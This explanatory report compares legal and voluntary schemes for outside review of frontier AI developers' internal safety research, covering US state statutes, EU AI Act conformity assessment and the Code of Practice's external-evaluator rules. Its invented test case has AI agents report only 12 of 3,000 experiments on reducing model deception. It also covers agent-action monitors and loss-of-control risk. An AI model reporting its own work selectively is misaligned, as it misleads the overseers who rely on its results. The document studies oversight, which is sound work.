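# Legal requirements for outside review of AI developers' internal safety research

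## What is being reviewed, and what a law can require

Companies that build the most capable AI models study whether those models are safe. Their staff test whether a model will help someone make a weapon, whether it deceives the people running it, and whether a filter stops the requests it should stop. Most of this research stays inside the company, which relies on it when deciding whether to release a model. Several governments have passed or proposed laws that let an outsider check the research or require the company to accept such a check. California, New York and Illinois have statutes, the European Union has its AI Act and an accompanying Code of Practice, and the US Congress is considering three bills. These measures differ greatly in what they let the outsider see.

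A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Heavier duties apply to a large frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. These definitions are nearly identical in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and in the California statute, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces.

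### From an experiment to a decision

Internal safety research means a developer's own experiments, evaluations and analyses of whether its models are safe and its safeguards work. A team runs the experiments and writes them up. Other staff use several of these write-ups to produce a risk assessment, the company's written judgment of how much danger a model poses. Executives read the risk assessment and decide what to do with the model. A mistake in an original experiment can carry through to that decision, and the executives making it have the least direct contact with the data.

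The state laws follow the same chain. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statutes define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally".

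Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. It matters because a company can get a lot out of a model it never sells. The Illinois and California statutes define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not count as deployment. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model. For internal use, it instead sends the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments.

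Events in November 2026 showed how much can depend on a single measurement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy, which includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and when automation is a plausible cause. Whether each condition holds is a research question. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, but took no part in its study of Anthropic. She interprets that study as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

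METR disagreed with Anthropic over a related question. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said it was plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much of the research AI does

AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor, now do a good deal of the work at these companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) contains an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. To get the figure, Anthropic had its own models rate the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Leading is a middling position on it. According to Soni's Reuters report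 *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research and was fully autonomous in none of it. (Soni puts the starting point at 1% in March.)

The estimate relies on Anthropic's models rating work that Anthropic's models had done, so it is partly a product of AI research and equally needs somebody to check it. It also covers all research and development, most of which is not safety work. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power overall, and about 12% of the computing power behind research that AI carried out itself. Both figures are probably low, because the company counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. Even so, AI-run research appears to have leaned further towards safety than the company's research as a whole.

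More direct evidence comes from a single safety project. gentic.news, summarising Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap the project set out to close, using 800 hours of computing and about $18,000. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. Choosing what to try next has been harder for the models, but they have improved at that too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test at difficult points in real research sessions, where Claude's score against the human researcher's choice rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

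Other evidence supports this. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that handles well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined AI's effect on the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own research probably explained most of the speed-up.

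The volume of research makes it hard to check. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. This screening can stop an agent from doing something forbidden, but it does not check whether the agent drew the right conclusion from an experiment.

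### Compliance audit, external evaluation and research review

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test its chemical-weapons filter on at least 500 dangerous questions before a release. Staff run the test, find that the filter blocks 99% of the questions, and conclude in their write-up that it will withstand determined attackers. Three outsiders then look at the study.

The first reviewer does a compliance audit, which checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. The auditor counts 500 questions, finds the right signature and date, and passes the study.

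The study next goes through an external evaluation, in which an outsider tests the model itself. The evaluator writes 300 new questions and submits them to the model. The filter blocks nearly all of them, so the study passes again.

The last outsider does a research review, checking whether the study's methods and data support its conclusion. The reviewer finds from the data that engineers had tuned the filter on the same 500 questions, so the 99% is weak evidence of how it handles new ones. Worse, the testers asked each question once and gave up when the filter blocked it, which a determined attacker would not do. The study therefore fails the review. The filter may still be good, and the evaluator's result even suggests that it is, but nobody should rely on this study for the claim about determined attackers.

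In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that the danger of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey had too small a sample, poor framing and answer options that were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed research up a great deal before automating it fully. METR still agreed with the conclusion because evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests of the model, supported it. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

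Writers on AI auditing divide the kinds of review slightly differently. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) separates compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. An adequacy review is broader than a research review, because a company could have sound studies and weak safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to do some of each kind of review. It argues that tests of a model in isolation can mislead, because risk also depends on the company's computing systems and its decision-making. A research reviewer most needs to know the exact conditions of a test, whether its result generalises, and whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. The paper adds that public information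 rarely reveals these things.

The kind of check also determines what the outsider needs to see. A compliance auditor can do much of the work with policies, internal records and staff interviews. An evaluator needs access to the model. A research reviewer needs the raw data and the code, and preferably a run registry, which is a record of every experiment started, including those that failed or went unreported.

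### What a law can require

A legislature that wants outsiders to know more has several steps open to it, and it can combine them.

1. **Ask for publication.** The developer posts a framework or a report where anyone can read it. The developer also writes it, and under the state laws may redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It has to describe what sort of material it took out and why, and keep the full version for five years.
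2. **Require confidential reports.** Officials receive material that the company would not put on its website. In California and Illinois this means the summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months. A summary of an assessment is two removes from the experiments underneath it.
3. **Require the developer to hire an auditor**, as Illinois will from 2028. Now an outsider gets through the door. But the company picks the auditor and pays the bill, which is why Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly one, and for cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and industry.
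4. **License the auditors.** Several US bills propose independent verification organisations, private auditors that need a government licence to check AI developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest something related, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.
5. **Let government inspect directly.** Officials demand documents or test the model themselves. The European Commission has powers of this kind. They depend on a government having enough people who can understand what they find.

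This list covers who does the checking, and a law has to settle separately what they check. A reviewer further down the list therefore does not necessarily see more of the research. An official with broad powers who only confirms that a risk assessment exists will learn less about the assessment than a hired reviewer with the raw data.

A law can also leave outside review optional. The California statute requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties, and to summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model it deploys. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. It found broad agreement that developers should assess risks and publish a framework, but no clear agreement on whether they must let outside evaluators in.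 The law firm Cooley sees the Illinois audit as the start of a move from disclosure to verification.

Voluntary review can give outsiders far more information than any published framework contains. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for the November assessment but kept the right to redact, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. But readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and a company can decline to invite reviewers again.

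### A test case

It is easier to compare laws by applying them all to the same study. The one below is invented.

A developer wants its model to give fewer deceptive answers. AI agents work on a training method for this and run 3,000 experiments. Their report describes 12 of them, in which deception fell from 6% to below 1%. Staff read the report and 20 verbatim transcripts of model output. The company then relies on the result in its risk assessment for internal use of the model.

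The report leaves out 2,988 runs. Most of them may have crashed or tested early versions of the method. It is also possible that deception did not fall in them at all, and with that many attempts, a few good results can occur by chance. Nobody can tell from the report, and 20 transcripts help little. The subject is also serious because a model that deceives its developer is harder to control, and the state laws include loss of control among the causes of catastrophic risk.

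A compliance auditor would ask whether the framework called for this study and whether the right people approved it, and as far as anyone can tell, the answer to both is yes. An external evaluator would measure deception in the finished model and might well find little, but would not learn whether the training method caused that result or would work on the next model. Only a research reviewer would ask for all 3,000 runs, the agents' reasons for choosing those 12, and the rule used to classify answers as deceptive.

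The company plans only internal use, which is not deployment, so any duty that begins with deployment does not apply. Depending on the law, an outsider might see a summary of the risk assessment, the agents' report, the 20 transcripts, or the runs that nobody wrote up.

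## Certification or self-assessment for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) does not require certificates for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build. It uses notified bodies only for some AI systems. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private certification firm, that a member state has designated to check products before sale. Companies must also take certain medical devices to one before selling them in the European Union.

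The Act treats systems and models separately. A system is an application, such as software that ranks job applicants. A model is the underlying technology, and a single general-purpose model can power many systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by level of risk, and the Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models.

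### Two procedures for high-risk systems

Certification exists only for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that already needs an outside check under one of the product laws in Annex I. The provider, meaning the company that puts its name on the system, has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Article 43 contains two procedures for showing this. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, includes both in full.

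Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring what it sells, complies with the Act. It also checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. If all is in order, the provider signs a declaration of conformity on its own responsibility, without needing outside approval.

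Under Annex VII, a notified body does the checking:

1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and hands over its technical documentation and the paperwork on its quality management system. It must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body.
2. The notified body assesses the quality management system.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. It can demand more evidence or more tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it runs its own.
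4. If every other reasonable means has failed, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters.
5. It issues a certificate or refuses one, with reasons. A certificate lasts up to four years for the uses in Annex III and five for AI in regulated products.
6. It comes back for periodic audits, can visit the premises where staff develop and test the system, and can test the system again. The provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance.

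Someone with the power to see the test data and demand new tests could do part of a research review, but few companies will ever have to undergo such a review.

Among the uses in Annex III, only biometrics can require assessment by a notified body. A provider of a remote biometric identification system, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database, may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards. European standards organisations write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission can write common specifications instead if those organisations fail to produce them. The provider must use a notified body if the standards do not exist yet or it has applied only part of them. If the police or an immigration authority will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified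 body.

Providers of every other system in Annex III follow internal control, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* summary. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to these uses without a new law from Parliament, but it must consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the draft devoted pages to setting up AI-specific notified bodies but hardly ever required anyone to use one.

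AI inside an already regulated product goes through that product's own procedure, and the assessor adds the AI requirements to the checks. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) of the German Accreditation Body, which vets certifiers, compared these product procedures with Annex VII in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They found that many of the product procedures don't include an audit of the quality management system. They consider an inspection of the AI alone inconclusive, because a system may keep learning after sale or behave in ways that nobody can predict by inspecting it.

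They also criticised the Commission's proposed fix, which would have added the audit but dropped the compulsory examination of the system. The final amendment of July 2026 requires both, but it leaves another gap they identified. If a product needs no outside check under the law that governs it, the AI in it is not high-risk under this provision. This excludes most custom-made medical devices, even when AI performs a safety function.

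### The track for general-purpose models

The Act defines conformity assessment as showing that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements, so notified bodies do not assess a model on its own. Articles 51 to 55 set separate duties for providers of general-purpose models.

Articles 51 and 52 determine which models have systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model without a notification, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

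Article 53 applies to general-purpose models with or without systemic risk. A provider must keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) on request. It must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless their models have systemic risk.

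Article 54 also requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The representative verifies that the documentation exists and that the provider has fulfilled its duties. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This is the closest requirement to an outside check in these five articles, but the provider picks the representative, who has no power to test the model.

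Article 55 adds four duties for a provider of a model with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses (adversarial testing) and documenting the results;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from developing the model;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay;
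- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Under Article 55, the company that trained the model evaluates it and judges its risks. The article does not require an outsider to do any of this or to approve it.

Until a harmonised standard is available, a provider can show that it has met these duties by following a code of practice, which the AI Office helps industry and other experts to draw up. Once there is a standard, the provider can follow that instead. A provider that does neither has to demonstrate some other adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

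A provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator starts by assuming that it has met the duties the standard covers. Following a code of practice gives no such presumption, as the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) confirm. Complying with either is not the same as being certified. The current Code of Practice asks its signatories to use outside evaluators in some circumstances, and the Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). These powers differ from certification because a regulator can choose which companies to investigate, while a certifier has to see every product before it goes on sale.

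A notified body could gain access to a frontier model in one narrow case, when the model's developer uses it to build a system that needs third-party assessment, such as a facial recognition system. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment and must assign the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf at the developer's expense. The notified body might get access to the model's parameters, but it would be assessing whether the facial recognition system meets the high-risk requirements. The developer's research on other subjects, such as biological weapons, would be irrelevant to that decision.

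### The postponement of July 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most rules for high-risk systems had been due to apply. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

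The European Union said the delay was mainly because standards, national authorities and the arrangements for assessing conformity were all late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that no member state had formally designated a notified body under the Act as of early 2026. To fill the gap, the amendments let notified bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, as long as they apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

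The postponement does not cover general-purpose models, and the amendments left the duties in Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. They did remove the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal implementing act. The Commission assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. So at the end of 2026 the duties that rely on self-assessment are in force for models, while the high-risk requirements that a notified body would check do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

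### The argument over certifying models

The obvious argument for certification is that a developer judging its own model wants it to pass. It has spent heavily on the model, and a bad result delays the release. Even without bad faith, staff may overlook weaknesses that an outsider would catch, such as the flaws METR found in the survey behind Anthropic's February risk report. Brundage and colleagues favour accredited outside auditors. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues for an EU audit system that goes beyond the Act and includes civil society. According to the paper, even for high-risk systems the Act often allows the company to audit itself, which auditors call first-party auditing.

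Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also argue that notified bodies help companies interpret the rules and tell regulators and standard-setters how those rules work in practice. Without this feedback, regulators know less. Their argument concerns high-risk systems in the draft Act, but it seems at least as important for frontier models, because a few companies hold most of the knowledge about them.

A notified body also has a conflict of interest, because the provider chooses and pays it. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private firms hired in this way. Certification would reduce but not eliminate the motive to pass a weak model. The new arrangement for systems that developers build on their own models may be better, because there the notified body answers to the Commission.

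The objections to certifying models are mostly practical, starting with the lack of settled standards to certify against. Standards are late even for fairly familiar uses such as hiring software, and experts agree much less on how to establish that a model will not deceive its developer. Yet under Article 43, missing standards are a reason for more outside scrutiny, since a provider of facial recognition must go to a notified body when it has no harmonised standard to follow. The assessor then has to rely on its own judgment, so it needs people with good judgment.

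Experts in frontier models are scarce, and a certificate from an unqualified body could be worse than none if buyers and officials trusted it. But certification firms have little reason to hire such experts until a law requires models to be certified. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that AI-specific notified bodies might never exist outside biometrics, for much the same reason. A legislature that wanted certifiers for models would probably have to announce the requirement first and give firms several years to prepare, and even that schedule could slip, as the high-risk deadlines have.

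Frequent updates are a harder problem because developers may release a new version every few months, and under Annex VII the notified body has to assess any change that could affect compliance. Checking each version thoroughly could delay releases, but a quick check could make the certificate a formality. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider described in advance and the first assessment covered. That would help with routine updates but would do little for a new model with abilities its developer did not expect.

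The reasoning of Jacobs and colleagues suggests another answer, which is to audit the organisation repeatedly. They have a professional interest in certification, but they are right that a single inspection reveals little about a system that changes. For frontier developers, this would mean certifying the company's practices more than each model. This is more feasible, but it makes the certificate less informative about any particular model.

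The remaining objection to certification is that if two or three firms certified every leading model, they would be obvious targets for thieves and foreign spies seeking developers' secrets. Annex VII reduces this risk by allowing remote access to data and making access to parameters a last resort, subject to trade secret law. These limits would also slow down an assessor who had good reason to look inside a model.

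These objections suggest that a certificate introduced today would be better evidence of a company's procedures than of its model's safety, but they do not show that self-assessment is reliable.

### The test case

The AI Act does not require general-purpose models to be certified, so no certifier would see the hypothetical study in which AI agents reported 12 of their 3,000 experiments on reducing deception. Article 55, which covers providers of models with systemic risk, may not apply either, because the company plans to use the model only internally. The Act defines a model's provider as someone who places it on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point.

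If the EU extended Annex VII to general-purpose models and the company decided to sell this one, the notified body would begin with the quality management system. It would check whether the company has a procedure for testing new training methods and whether staff followed it, which they apparently did. Next it would read the technical documentation, which might include the agents' report. It would also have access to the data sets used to train, validate and test the model, but the logs of 2,988 unreported experiments do not clearly belong to any of these.

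The assessor could still demand the logs as further evidence under Annex VII if they would help it assess whether the product meets the Act's requirements. But it would need a reason to ask, and a tidy report of 12 successful experiments does not give it one. If it distrusted the company's figures, it would more likely test the finished model itself. It might find few deceptive answers and issue the certificate without learning whether the training method contributed to that result.

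## The EU Code of Practice and its outside evaluators

Article 55 of the AI Act lets a developer test its own model, but most of the leading Western developers have promised more by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. In its Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to having independent outsiders test their most capable models before release, with two exemptions. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the Commission, spent nine months drafting the text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. The Commission has since issued some guidance on it and plans to review the Code at least every two years.

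### What a signature does

The Code is voluntary, and a company can withdraw its signature at any time. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use the Code to show they comply with the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the main benefit of signing is that the Commission concentrates its enforcement on whether a signatory keeps to the Code.

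The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter matters to few of the other signatories. The chairs who led the drafting wrote, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk.

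Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list of signatories either.

A company that doesn't sign the Code must tell the AI Office what measures it takes and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. The Commission has warned such companies to expect more requests for information and model access. The Code therefore puts some pressure even on Meta. If Meta released a model with systemic risk that no outsider had tested, a gap analysis would show this departure from the Code, and Meta would have to defend it.

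### When an outsider must test a model

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it carries out a full risk assessment, which includes tests by its own staff. Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the model as well, unless an exemption applies.

The duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so an outside test of a model's hacking skills does not cover biological weapons. Signatories must always consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They add any others they identify.

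The duty can apply again after release. A company must repeat the full assessment if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, perhaps because the model has new tools or has been involved in a serious incident. For its most capable models, it must normally update the assessment every six months. It doesn't have to redo any part that is still appropriate, so it may be able to rely on an earlier outside test.

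An evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk it is assessing and experience in testing models. It must also have proper information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. To count as independent, it must not depend on the company for its finances, operations or management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions.

Under these definitions, an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer looks financially dependent, but the chapter gives no threshold. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. In July 2026 it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, who asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. For now,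 the developer chooses the evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office.

### The two exemptions

A company can skip the outside test for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model, called the safe reference model. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. Otherwise, it must have gone through the full assessment, the company must have judged its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received a report on it.
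2. The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The chapter presumes this for the company's own models. It also presumes it for another developer's model if the company has everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
3. There is no other reasonable ground to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference model. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must also score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, but the company may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The two models must have no known differences, for example in their abilities, tendencies or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. The company must allow a safety margin for uncertainty. If the reference model later loses its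 status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

A new flagship model will usually fail the benchmark condition, because companies release flagships to outperform their predecessors. The exemption is reasonable for smaller or cheaper models, but outside evaluators may never have tested the reference model, which could predate the Code or have been released under the other exemption. The condition about *known* differences is also weak. A model could be no more capable than the last one yet more inclined to deceive, and outside evaluators are there partly to discover such differences.

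The other exemption applies when a company fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite looking for one. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty from the missing test when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. If it still finds them acceptable, it can release the model.

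The appendix sets no minimum fee and does not stop a company from offering terms that good evaluators would turn down. The main safeguard is that the company must justify the exemption to the AI Office. That would be hard to do for a common type of test now that the AI Office has brought together a group of evaluation experts, though some of them may be busy or lack the right speciality.

A company doesn't need advance approval to use either exemption. It normally sends the AI Office its justification by the day the model goes on sale. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must cover whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to release the model, but the company can leave its justification for not using any until the full report.

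### What evaluators get

Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of resources as the company's own testing teams:

- **Access to the model.** Where appropriate this includes its internal activations, its raw output scores and its written reasoning, along with the version that has the fewest safeguards. Some developers keep a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse dangerous requests.
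- **Information**, such as the model's specification, relevant training data, test sets and the results of past evaluations.
- **Time** to design, run and analyse the tests. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.
- **Computing power and engineering support**, enough for long runs, repeats and fixing bugs that would make a model look less capable than it is.

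The company cannot store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. But words like "adequate" and "as appropriate" allow it to limit access, and it may take security into account when considering requests to see the model's internals. A dispute over access could easily take up much of the 20 days.

Measure 3.5 gives outsiders firmer rights after a model's release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its reasoning where available, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. The exemption for similarly safe models also applies.

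Evaluators who test a model before release cannot rely on such a publication deadline. The company must attach any available reports from them to its own, while respecting confidentiality agreements and leaving the evaluators in control of publication. A strict enough confidentiality agreement could still keep the findings from the public.

### The report to the AI Office

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report must be unredacted, except where national security law requires cuts. In it, the company justifies its view that the risks are acceptable and sets out the conditions under which that view would no longer hold. The company also explains how it decided to go ahead and whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision, though it doesn't have to follow their advice.

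The company's report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and describe the tasks, the scoring and the efforts to bring out the model's full abilities. For each relevant evaluation, the company must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. Random selection makes it harder to show officials only flattering examples, but five samples will seldom reveal a rare failure.

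Evaluations must also be reproducible and have internal validity, which the chapter illustrates with adequate sample sizes, repeated runs and keeping test questions out of training data. A company can show reproducibility by giving the AI Office enough of the data and code, or through a successful peer review or reproduction by an independent third party. These are examples, and a company can use other methods.

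Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this kind of reporting has an important gap. Safety researchers decide what "safe" means, what counts as conclusive evidence and when to stop testing, but she writes that companies don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy to make them visible. The criticism is largely fair, though Measure 10.1 of the Code does require signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and provide them if the AI Office asks. Officials have to know enough to ask, and outside evaluators have no right to request this information.

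The public gets much less information. If publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the company posts a summary with sensitive material removed. It does not have to do this for a similarly safe model.

### How the rule survived the drafting

Outside testing was disputed from the start. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. In CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Caroli considered the rule on external evaluators probably the most notable concession to industry between the first draft and the second. A decision tree in the second draft limited outside assessment before release to residual cases. The drafters also stated that such an assessment was not government pre-approval, which companies had feared.

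Companies wanted the rest of the requirement removed. Elias Papadopoulos of the lobby group DOT Europe complained to Euronews (2025) that mandatory third-party assessment "unfortunately remains in the new draft" although the Act did not require it. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, cited Recital 114 of the Act, which allows internal or external testing. It also argued that the science of evaluation was immature, that few outsiders could do the work, and that compulsory tests would use up limited resources without a clear benefit.

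The paper proposed that the Code merely encourage an outside assessment before release, and only when the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the company lacked the expertise to assess those risks itself, and it could find a qualified assessor.

Critics on the other side thought the third draft had already conceded too much. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, objected that companies could avoid outside assessment because of their internal expertise or because a model was "similarly safe" to another. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, also warned that the drafters had weakened external audits. Caroli reported that groups focused on long-term risks wanted the assessments to be mandatory, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed.

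The final text has no exemption for internal expertise. It keeps the exemptions for similarly safe models and for companies that fail to find an evaluator, which answer companies' complaints about wasted effort and scarce evaluators. This seems right, because more expertise does not reduce a company's interest in seeing its own model pass. The legal objection, that the code asks for more than the Act does, has more force. The drafters could ask for more because the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse to sign must now explain how their own approach compares with it.

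ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* welcomed the requirement but noted "potential loopholes". Caroli had warned during the drafting that a code written against industry would have no legitimacy, because signing is voluntary. Most of the big developers did sign, which probably required some compromise.

### How far the rule reaches

Appendix 3.5 provides for external evaluation that is closer to research review than an ordinary test of a finished model is. The evaluations must assess how well safeguards work, including under attack, in depth proportional to how much the company's case depends on them. Evaluators can also receive test sets, relevant training data and past results. An evaluator who compared the tuning data with the test set could have spotted the flaw in the chemical-weapons filter study from the first section.

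No clause of the Code specifically entitles an evaluator to the full experimental records behind a safeguard, the code that produced them or interviews with the researchers. The Code's list of information for evaluators is a minimum, so an evaluator can ask for these things, but the company can reply that they aren't needed to test the model. The company also doesn't have to answer an evaluator who doubts its internal study, and only has to describe what influence the evaluator had.

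The chapter's rules on corporate governance (Commitment 8) could also lead to outside review. A company's board must receive assurance from internal staff and, "as appropriate", from outsiders such as auditors that the company's risk management is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these rules and includes a checklist for companies. An outside auditor hired for this purpose could examine a safety study closely, but would work for the company.

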